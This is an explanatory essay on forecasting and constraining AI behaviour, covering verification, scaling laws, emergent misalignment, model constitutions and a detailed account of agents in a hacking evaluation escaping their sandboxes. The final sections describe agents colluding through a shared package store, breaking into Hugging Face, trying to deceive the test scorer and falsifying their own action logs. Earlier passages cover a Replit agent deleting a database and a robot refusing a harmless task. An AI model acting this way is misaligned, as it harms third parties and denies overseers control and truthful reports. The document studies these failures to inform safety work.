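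In 2026, the memory of a graphics processor limited how large a network could be verified in practice. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, divided a network's weights between two processors and obtained a complete proof for a large image classifier. Networks for the same set of pictures in the 2025 competition had 2.5 to 3.8 million weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin also calculated guaranteed limits on the output of a network with over a billion weights in one layer. Such limits can be true but too loose to prove anything useful, as in the toy network.

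*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) claims that exact verification is impractical for networks with more than a few thousand neurons. This looks too pessimistic as a general limit, given the proof for the image classifier. The difficulty depends on the question being checked as well as the size of the network. Questions about small changes to one picture can be feasible to check on a network with millions of weights, but in 2017 the checker could not answer a question about nearly all possible encounters on a network with 13,000 weights.

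Checking a language model's behavior on every possible input is far out of reach. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a checker that can only try inputs may have to try all of them. If a model's vocabulary has 50,000 pieces of text, there are about 10^47 possible inputs that are ten pieces long. The paper concludes that practical verification needs a set of inputs with enough structure that many can be checked at once, as the five numbers in ACAS Xu have.

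### The price of control

Even a perfect checker cannot help if the agent has too few ways to respond. In the 1950s W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, expressed this limit in his law of requisite variety. Suppose a controller faces *D* kinds of disturbance and has *R* possible responses. Suppose also that if it gives the same response to two different disturbances, the outcomes are different. Then the number of different outcomes, *O*, satisfies

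*O* ≥ *D* / *R*

If there are 100 kinds of disturbance and the controller has 10 responses, it has to use at least one response for 10 or more disturbances. Those disturbances lead to different outcomes, so at least 10 outcomes remain, however the controller chooses its responses. It would need 100 responses to produce the same outcome every time.

Removing actions from an agent can therefore reduce its control over its surroundings. If the designer bans five of the ten responses, at least 20 outcomes remain, and some of the new ones may be harmful. To fix the problem with the slow aircraft, Bak and Tran instead suggested starting the turn from farther away or giving the system another option, "do not turn".

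Safety usually requires less than complete control, though. If 20 outcomes are acceptable, the law does not rule out a controller with five responses. The water tank needs only two valve positions because any level between the limits is acceptable.

The law applies only when different disturbances lead to different outcomes under the same response. If somebody adds an overflow pipe to the tank, the water stops at the same level however much flows in, so the inequality no longer applies. A designer can sometimes get more safety by changing the surroundings in this way than by improving the controller.

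### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a similar approach for much more capable systems. Like a shield, it needs a mathematical model of the world and a specification of which effects are acceptable. It also needs a verifier, which must prove that the AI meets the specification in the model. The paper argues that AI may soon be at least as critical to safety as infrastructure that already has to meet strict standards. It proposes requiring developers to show that systems above some level of risk or capability are safe. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had gone further in 2023, arguing that provable safety is the only path to controllable general AI.

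Dalrymple and colleagues expect that systems with such guarantees could compete with systems without them. The shielding experiments offer some support, since the shielded learners did at least as well as the unshielded ones, but only in worlds simple enough to model.

The main doubt is whether anyone can build an adequate model of the world. Four numbers describe the flows in the water tank, but a model for an AI that sends messages or manages a hospital would have to cover how people respond to the AI. If the model leaves out something important, the system can still be dangerous even when the proof is valid.

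Supporters can reply that a model doesn't have to be exact, as long as it allows for everything that might happen. The tank's designer, for example, only needed to know the most water people could use, not how much they would use. But if that maximum were even slightly more than 1 liter a second, the inflow might not keep up, and the tank could run dry with the valve open. No shield could then guarantee safety from any state, and the designer would have to install a stronger pump or settle for a probabilistic guarantee.

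*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) pursues guarantees of that weaker kind, for environments where chance affects the outcome. In such environments, a designer has to limit the risk over the whole run, because small risks add up. If each action carries an independent 0.1% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 actions is about 63%.

Another reply is that the system can check its model as it operates. If the shield records the water level falling faster than the model allows, the model is wrong, and the controller can switch to a backup plan. This works when the warning comes before the harm and a safe backup exists. The tank's controller can sound an alarm and wait for an engineer, but an aircraft doesn't have this backup because it cannot stop in midair.

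Supporters could also limit the proposal to machines whose surroundings people understand well, where the evidence is strongest. This would leave out the general systems that Tegmark and Omohundro had in mind, for which they hope AI itself will find the proofs. But checking a proof can confirm only that its conclusion follows from the model, so people would still have to test the model against the world.

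## Language models and the rules written for them

A language model writes text one piece at a time, giving a probability to every possible next piece and picking one. Nobody can check a large model on every possible input, so its developers rely on forecasts that extrapolate from smaller models or smaller tests. They also rely on rules, which they write in ordinary words and train the model to follow.

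### How a language model learns from outcomes

Training starts with text that people wrote. A program compares the model's probabilities with the piece of text that came next, and adjusts the weights to make that piece more likely. At this stage the model only predicts text. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, it writes replies or carries out tasks and learns from the scores that a person or another program gives the results. Developers and their customers can also *fine-tune* a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples.

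The weights usually stay fixed after release, but the model's behavior also depends on its context, the text it is working from. An agent that runs a command, reads the error message and tries a different command has learned from an outcome without a change to its weights. Some products save notes from earlier conversations and add them to later contexts, so this kind of learning can last for months. Developers may also use people's reactions to train an updated version. Even with fixed weights, the designer does not know in advance which contexts the model will be given.

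### What scaling laws forecast

Developers can forecast a model's average error in predicting text, which they call its *loss*. If the model gave the piece that actually came next a probability of 1/4, its loss on that piece is −ln(1/4), or about 1.39. If it gave that piece a probability of 1/2, the loss is about 0.69. Averaged over a large amount of text, the loss falls smoothly as models grow. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, give the usual formula, which goes back to work by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022:

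loss(*N*) ∝ *N*^(−*α*)

Here *N* is the number of weights and *α* is a constant that researchers estimate from small models. If *α* is 0.1, a model ten times larger has about 21% less loss, and one a thousand times larger has about half the loss. Similar laws hold for the amount of training data and computing power.

According to its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss by extrapolating from much smaller models trained in the same way. This was a successful outcome prediction, but a model's loss does not show which questions it will be able to answer.

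### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022 Wei and colleagues described abilities that appeared abruptly in language models above a certain size. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until they reached that size, and then improved quickly. *Emergence* (2025) notes that they listed 137 such abilities. If they were right, a developer could predict a model's loss and still be surprised by its abilities.

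Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that the jumps come from the way researchers score the tasks. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit number, and the researchers count the answer as correct only if every digit is right. If the model's chance of getting each digit right rises steadily, and errors are independent, its score will still shoot up:

| Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
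|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

A researcher who plotted the first column would see the ability coming. One who plotted the second would see almost nothing until late.

Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), disagreed. They found that performance on certain tasks improves only once the loss falls below a particular threshold, even on a smooth measure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. Researchers are also still trying to forecast scores on particular tasks, as in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026).

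On either view, a new ability can still surprise developers. If the ability improves smoothly, they get warning only if someone thinks to measure it before it appears. Anticipating an ability that appears at a threshold requires knowing where the threshold is, which is difficult before any model has crossed it.

### Forecasting rare replies

A developer might test a model on 1,000 questions, see no dangerous replies, and release it to people who ask it a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from the same 1,000 questions. A model that refuses to answer a question may still have a small probability of giving a dangerous answer. The researchers call this the question's *elicitation probability*, and estimate it by sampling many replies or by using the probabilities the model assigns to a particular reply.

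They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grow as the number of questions increases. Let *Q*(*n*) be the level that only one question in *n* reaches. For large *n*, they assume that

−log *Q*(*n*) ≈ *c* × *n*^(−*k*)

and estimate *c* and *k* from the ten riskiest questions in the test. In an example with invented numbers, one question in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 100 million, and one in 1,000 has at least 1 in 10,000. The number of zeros has halved from eight to four, so the formula predicts two zeros for one question in 10,000 and one zero for one in 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 questions would then produce a dangerous reply about one time in ten, although the test of 1,000 questions would probably have shown nothing.

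To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write many questions asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some misses were large. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the questions.

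They also forecast whether different instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer across the instructions were off by 0.05 on average.

The method assumes that users will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers did. People who change their questions after the model refuses break this assumption. Sampling enough replies also takes a lot of computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number needed by steering the model toward harmful replies and then correcting the estimate for the steering. Both methods require the developer to decide in advance which behavior to look for.

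### Training on insecure code

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for Python code and the assistant supplies code with security holes the user didn't request. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. Few developers would have thought to test for this behavior. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the model praising dictators and recommending crimes.

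*Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarizes two controls that the researchers ran. In one, they trained the model on secure code. In the other, they trained it on insecure code but changed the requests so that the user wanted the code for a harmless educational purpose, such as a security course. Neither control produced the same effect. Since the code in the second control was nearly identical to the code in the original experiment, the effect seems to come from what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions.

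How often the model misbehaves depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that about 20% of the answers were misaligned on eight questions that the original researchers had picked afterward because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports a rate of about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

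Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI and called it surprising (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They also produced it by training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. In another experiment, they used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers. The model became broadly misaligned even though it received only a score for each answer and had no malicious text to imitate.

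Examples placed in a model's context can cause misaligned answers without further training. In an experiment by Afonin and colleagues, cited by Schreiber and Goldstein, models given examples of bad medical or security advice gave misaligned answers 2 to 17% of the time. Examples of insecure code had no effect.

### Explanations and doubts

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the network with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. They identified the ten features, out of 2.1 million, that most strongly controlled the misalignment. The most effective corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

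On this account, the model had already learned to represent malicious characters from its training text, and fine-tuning made one of these representations more active. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar features in other models to web documents about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that blocking a small set of such features throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero.

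A rival explanation is that fine-tuning wears away the good behavior that developers trained into the model. Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for this, since models that were better aligned at the start deteriorated more. But Wang and colleagues saw about as much misalignment when they fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training, which is hard to explain if the misalignment comes only from losing such training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) concludes that the question is still open, partly because researchers have tested each explanation on different models and data.

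The effect is also less general than it first appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 openly available models on insecure code, each twice from different random starting points, and found consistent misalignment in only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights. The misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven runs where it appeared, stopping training early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

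*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds the effect brittle and suggests that features of the training data, such as the length of the answers, may explain part of it. *Position* (2026) reports misalignment in about 5% of coherent answers after training on harmless but unusual preferences, including aesthetic ones. Other researchers have reported similar rates for some models trained on malicious data, so a low rate is weak evidence that the content of the training data caused the misalignment.

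Now that developers know about the effect, they can test for it and may be able to predict it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning partly predicted how misaligned its answers would be afterward. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic-persona feature sometimes revealed misalignment before it appeared in the model's answers.

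Repairing a model is less certain. Wang and colleagues reported that training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment from insecure code. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes misaligned models that were trained on up to 10,000 examples of good behavior. Afterward, GPT-4o passed the standard test almost perfectly. It still gave misaligned answers to two of the eight questions when its instructions resembled the original coding data, which a developer who ran only the standard test would have missed.

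### Does an agent do the same thing twice?

Even a model that nobody has tampered with may succeed at a task one day and fail at it the next. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on web research and simulated customer service. They ran every task five times and turned off deliberate randomness where the model allowed it. Small differences in how the servers did the arithmetic could still change the result.

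They measured consistency on each task as

(2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. One that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. Consistency was low for all the models, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time, but in a different order. Rewording a request without changing its meaning also altered the results of many models.

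Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much faster. But recent models' stated confidence matches their actual success rates more closely, and the newest models broke fewer of the customer-service rules, such as the rule to verify a customer's identity.

An inconsistent model can still be reliable on some tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an older test in which GPT-4o succeeded at 61% of customer-service tasks on one try, but at only 25% on all eight tries. If it had had the same independent 61% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded on all eight tries at only 2% of them. So it must have almost always succeeded on some tasks, and an owner who knew which ones could rely on it for those.

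Hägele and colleagues asked whether models' errors are consistent. They divided the error on each question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from run to run. Suppose a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A model that is right half the time has an error of 0.5, and half of that error (0.25) is variance. A model that is right 90% of the time has an error of 0.1, and 90% of that error (0.09) is variance.

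In this simple case, variance makes up a smaller share of the error on harder questions. Hägele and colleagues found the reverse when they tested language models on science, programming and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of error that came from variance, and the questions that took longest tended to be the hardest. The models were from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, so newer ones may differ. In one family of models, the errors of larger versions were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy.

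A designer can reduce this kind of error by running the model several times and combining the answers. This works for a calculation, but not for an agent that has already sent the email or deleted the file on its first run.

### Constitutions for robots

Written rules are supposed to make learning agents behave better without anyone predicting each action. In 2009 roboticists said they could not program Asimov's laws into a robot because the laws were in English. Language models have removed that obstacle, since a developer can put the laws at the start of a model's context.

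In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well this works. They built the ASIMOV Benchmark, a collection of situations based on pictures taken by robots, hospital reports of injuries, and science fiction. Where a picture showed nothing dangerous, they had a model add a hazard, such as a small child next to the robot. The model under test decided whether an instruction broke its list of rules, or *constitution*, and the researchers compared its decisions with human judgments of whether the instruction was undesirable.

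They also ran an adversarial version, in which they told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but to keep following its constitution. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Rules given to the model | Agreement with people | Agreement in the adversarial version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Nine rules written by Anthropic | 86.4% | 69.8% |
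| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The rules made little difference when the model's own values were sound, though the comparison with no rules is imperfect because the model was then asked whether the instruction was desirable, which is a vaguer question. When its values were reversed, long and specific constitutions helped much more than short ones. Applying a rule such as "Do not exit the fenced area" depends little on a model's views about good and evil, whereas applying the First Law depends on what the model counts as harm.

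The researchers generated the amendments automatically, using a model that invents a situation in which a rule gives a bad result, then rewrites the rule to allow for it. For example, the First Law could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery because the surgery injures the patient. Ten rounds of amendments improved the list of 128 rules but made the three laws worse, lowering their average score across both versions from 75.1% to 67.7%. The amended list of 128 rules is about 300,000 characters long, so few people would read all of it.

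Sermanet and colleagues concluded that no perfect constitution exists, because nobody can fully predict the future and every list will leave out some cases. In a live demonstration, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because its constitution required it to protect fragile items. The benchmark tests only whether a model recognizes a bad instruction, not whether a robot would refuse to carry it out.

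### Rules or judgment

Developers of chatbots face the same choice between specific rules and general principles. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave, relies mostly on Claude's judgment. Anthropic accepts that rules can make a model's actions more predictable and easier to test, but objects that a model may apply them badly in situations nobody anticipated. It compares Claude to an experienced professional whom an employer trusts to do more than follow a checklist.

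The constitution contains a few absolute prohibitions, which Anthropic calls *hard constraints*. One forbids Claude from giving significant help to anyone attempting an attack with biological weapons. A fixed rule makes most sense in a case like this, where a single mistake could be catastrophic and exceptions are hard to imagine. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany observes that many parts of the document state broad principles instead of clear-cut rules, but that it still gives concrete guidance through examples and ranked priorities.

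OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as a public framework for how the company's models should behave. The Model Spec sets default behavior and ranks instructions by authority. For example, if a developer tells the model to reply only with a single haiku and a user asks for three, the model should write one. It is easier to check whether the model followed this rule than whether it showed good judgment, and people outside the company can also see when the model has broken the rule.

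The choice depends partly on how far developers can trust the model's values. A model with good values can use judgment to handle cases that the rules missed, such as the banana. DeepMind's adversarial test shows what can go wrong if the values are bad, and emergent misalignment shows that fairly little training can make a well-behaved model malicious. However, the DeepMind researchers told their reversed model to keep obeying its constitution, whereas a model that became malicious through training might ignore specific rules as well.

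### How well models follow their rules

Guo and Wolfe measured how often OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026). They used language models to help write 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the document, and at least one researcher reviewed each conversation. GPT-5 Thinking graded every reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a reply counted as compliant if the median of its five grades was 6 or 7.

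GPT-4o complied in 72% of the conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Some of the improvement is expected, because the Model Spec has changed since OpenAI trained the older models. Guo and Wolfe also warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the conversations are simple and everyday, without tricks, and a trivial lapse in style counts as much as a dangerous answer.

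OpenAI's model graded these tests, and its errors might favor replies like its own. *SpecEval* (Ahmed et al., 2026) audited 16 models from six developers, also using each developer's own model as the judge, and still found gaps of up to 20% in consistency among the specification, the model's replies and the judge. A model may therefore fall short of its developer's specification even when the developer's own model is the judge.

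Compliance can also get worse when a developer updates a model. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users more, contrary to the company's own specification. According to *SpecEval*, OpenAI blamed how it had weighted different kinds of feedback in training. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* recommends that developers report compliance both before and after release, along with any serious violations.

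### Why a learned rule is not a guarantee

The way a language model chooses text explains why training alone cannot make a rule absolute. The network gives each possible next piece *i* a score *z_i* and converts the scores into probabilities:

*P_i* = *e*^(*z_i*) / (*e*^(*z_1*) + *e*^(*z_2*) + … )

Training can lower the score of a forbidden piece, but *e* raised to any finite score is greater than zero, so the piece keeps some probability. Training therefore makes forbidden replies rarer, but the model can still produce them. Jones and colleagues found that questions a model nearly always refused sometimes produced useful instructions after enough attempts.

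A small probability matters more when a model has many users. Suppose training reduces the chance of a forbidden reply to each query from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 million. If the model answers a billion queries a day, it will still give about 100 forbidden replies a day.

The software that picks the next piece of text often discards the least likely candidates, which makes some replies impossible. But the probabilities depend on the context, so a reply ruled out in one conversation may be possible in another. Anthropic's hard constraints are absolute as instructions, but to the extent that they work through training, they only improve statistical predictions of what Claude will do.

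A designer who wants a guarantee has to enforce the rule outside the model, by adding a shield or withholding a tool. Rabanser and colleagues mention an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. The same command would have failed if the assistant had lacked permission to delete the database.

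## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. To keep the tests safe, it ran the models in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers designed to keep them off the internet. Some of the agents escaped anyway, and hundreds helped break into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

A sandbox constrains an agent's surroundings, as disconnecting the third lever did for the lever learner. If the agent can't escape, the designer doesn't have to predict what it will do inside. But these agents' task was to find and exploit weaknesses in software, which takes the same skill as breaking out of a sandbox.

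### The task and the confinement

OpenAI's incident report of August 2026 describes the test, ExploitGym. Each agent had to attack a target program and bring back a *flag*, a piece of data that proves the attack worked. It was instructed to use only one specified weakness in the program, with a warning that any other method would fail. OpenAI switched off the filters that block hacking requests from customers to measure the most the models could do.

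OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. But the agents could install software from an internal package store, which many of them shared and which had its own internet connection.

Much of what people know about the agents' behavior comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use.

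### From a message board to an attack

OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents on July 7. The next day, some of them found they could leave messages for one another in the package store. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. Agents had also reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the store.

About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on July 11. They ran code on 41 of the company's servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed connected with hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

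Early on July 12, many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13 and disclosed the breach on July 16, still unaware that the agents were OpenAI's. OpenAI made the connection only on July 20, after an alert about agents intruding on its own research systems. Wiener had warned in 1960 that people might understand a machine's actions too late, as happened here.

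### How isolation simplifies prediction

Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, no more than 6% of them used the message board. If the agents had really been isolated, a developer could have treated this as a rare behavior and estimated its rate from a sample. But one agent's discovery changed the environment of all the others, much as one seller's prices changed what its rival learned. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started and were active during it. More than 90% of them joined the attack.

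Isolating agents simplifies a designer's work. Suppose each agent has only two possible states. If the agents are isolated, a designer can learn what any of them might do by examining the two states of one agent. If 1,200 agents can affect one another, their combined system has 2^1,200 possible states, or about 10^361. Once the agents could communicate, tests of single agents no longer covered what the group could do.

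Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could only help others, which a designer would not expect from programs trained to earn their own scores. An OpenAI researcher told METR that training in teamwork might explain this. OpenAI likewise suspects that the habit of communicating spread from tasks where it had allowed agents to work together. METR's investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training.

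### Why the agents attacked

METR concluded that most of the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Early accounts, including one by Fortune (2026) in July, had instead said that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test.

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a shortcut that produced the correct flag for any task. But some had read the published paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they looked for ways to deceive it. Many also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR studied contain small falsifications.

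The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have passed by submitting the one they had. This is a hard case for outcome prediction because a designer who knew the agents' goal and the real scorer would have expected them to submit the flag and stop. To predict the attack, the designer would also have needed to know that the agents had a false belief about the test, or, in Bellot and colleagues' terms, that they were not grounded.

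METR's evidence about the agents' motives is tentative. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for its researchers to read themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, it classified about 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' records. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and says the two motives were often hard to separate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, however, describes looking up solutions online as a primary motive.

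According to both accounts, impossible tasks played a large part. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the attack. Some may be solvable, but ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the test's target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way, so an agent given one of those could succeed only by cheating.

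The instructions did not stop the agents, though many noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner. Another acknowledged the limit and continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered it.

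### Foreseen in kind

OpenAI had foreseen this kind of behavior. A decade earlier, its researchers had described *reward hacking*, in which a program earns a high score in a way its designer did not intend. Their example was a program that was supposed to win a boat race but circled to hit the same targets repeatedly. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* reports that in 2025 METR documented models cheating on tests and found that telling them not to cheat had little effect. OpenAI had also considered that agents might attempt unauthorized connections to the internet, since it built the sandbox partly to prevent them.

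By July the company had much more specific evidence. During training in May, agents left notes for one another in the package store and gained access to the internet. One agent used someone else's exposed login details to search Hugging Face for a missing file. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May.

On June 27 a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were again using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. A week later the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI fixed the weakness it knew about and rebuilt the store, which erased the messages. It resumed testing on July 7. The leaders handling the crash did not know about the message board or realize what the communication meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes the report as showing that OpenAI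 missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

Erasing the messages reset only part of the system's state. The research model had trained during the weeks when the board and the internet were accessible. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating and unauthorized communication became more common over a training run that contributed to the model. It says that training then reinforced the cheating, which may have made the model more likely to try similar methods in the July tests. Imperfect confinement during training may therefore have helped make the model better at getting around confinement later.

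Other details would have been very hard to foresee. Nobody at OpenAI knew about the particular software flaws, and it would have taken unusual insight to guess that agents would attack another company to learn about a check that did not exist. But to act, the designers only needed to know that agents had already communicated and reached the internet when they should have been unable to do either.

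### Wrong about the agent or wrong about the sandbox?

OpenAI made both mistakes. It did not expect agents to keep trying for days on impossible tasks, or to cooperate with agents that had different tasks. It also described the sandbox as isolated, even though every agent shared a store connected to the internet.

The mistake about the sandbox mattered more for Hugging Face. If the sandbox had held, the agents could have schemed for a week without harming anyone outside OpenAI. But the two mistakes are connected, because designers decide how strong to make a barrier by predicting what it will have to contain. OpenAI says it balanced security against usefulness based on how it understood the threat at the time.

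The company had tested and validated the sandbox, but a test covers only the attacks that somebody tries. A software barrier, like the agent it contains, has states that its designers have not examined. Verifying a controller together with its surroundings, as Bak and Tran did for aircraft, requires a description of everything those surroundings can do. For the sandbox, that description would have had to cover every behavior of the package store, including its flaws, and nobody had one.

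OpenAI made a simpler mistake in September 2026. One of its research models gained limited access to the internet through a configuration error, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The designers thought a route was closed when it was open. An agent looking for a way out would be expected to use it, so the designers were mainly wrong about the confinement.

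The Decoder reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's agents had also escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. An escape means, by definition, that the designers were wrong about the confinement. Whether they also misjudged the agents depends on what they expected the agents to try, which is one reason METR wants independent researchers to investigate the causes of serious incidents or at least review the companies' findings.

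METR's investigation shows how limited such access can be. OpenAI and METR agreed in advance on seven questions, which did not cover the safeguards or the company's response. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, although METR says it noted any omission that was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also acknowledges that it weighed the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators.

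### Pausing training

OpenAI shut down the research model in July. In August it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to safety and security work (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. After the September escape, it again stopped training its most capable models, for 11 days.

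A pause is the strictest constraint available to a developer, because a model that isn't running cannot do anything. The case for a pause is that people should stop making agents more capable until they can control the ones they have. A pause constrains a model only while it lasts, so its value depends on what the developer fixes in the meantime. The September escape happened after the August pause and the first round of security work, which suggests that OpenAI had not fixed enough.

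A pause also constrains only the company that adopts it. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including freely available ones, to reach similar abilities soon. It reports that the August work caused significant costs and delays, which other developers might not accept voluntarily.

### Building a stronger sandbox

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes a new approach in which models train offline behind several layers of protection. Cutting the internet connection is closer to removing the third lever than to guarding it. But agents trained this way cannot practice on the live internet, where customers will want some of them to work.

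OpenAI then had teams of agents attack the new defenses. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the internet and found ways to communicate, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they had used. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Training resumed on October 1.

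That conclusion is weaker than a guarantee, because routes may still exist that are difficult to use or that the attacking agents missed. KataGo's developers also repaired a known weakness, and the adversary found a variation after more training. On October 22, METR and Redwood reported several new weaknesses found in OpenAI's systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

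### Watching the agents and retraining them

OpenAI already had programs that check a model's *chain of thought*, the text it writes while working out what to do, for signs of misbehavior. It was not running them on the ExploitGym tests. The company estimates that the current version of these programs would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It now requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations.

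The estimate relies on hindsight, because OpenAI improved the monitors after learning what to look for. Monitoring also works only while agents write their plans down openly. The agents in July did little to disguise their reasoning, apparently because they assumed the scorer would not read it, and later agents may not make that assumption.

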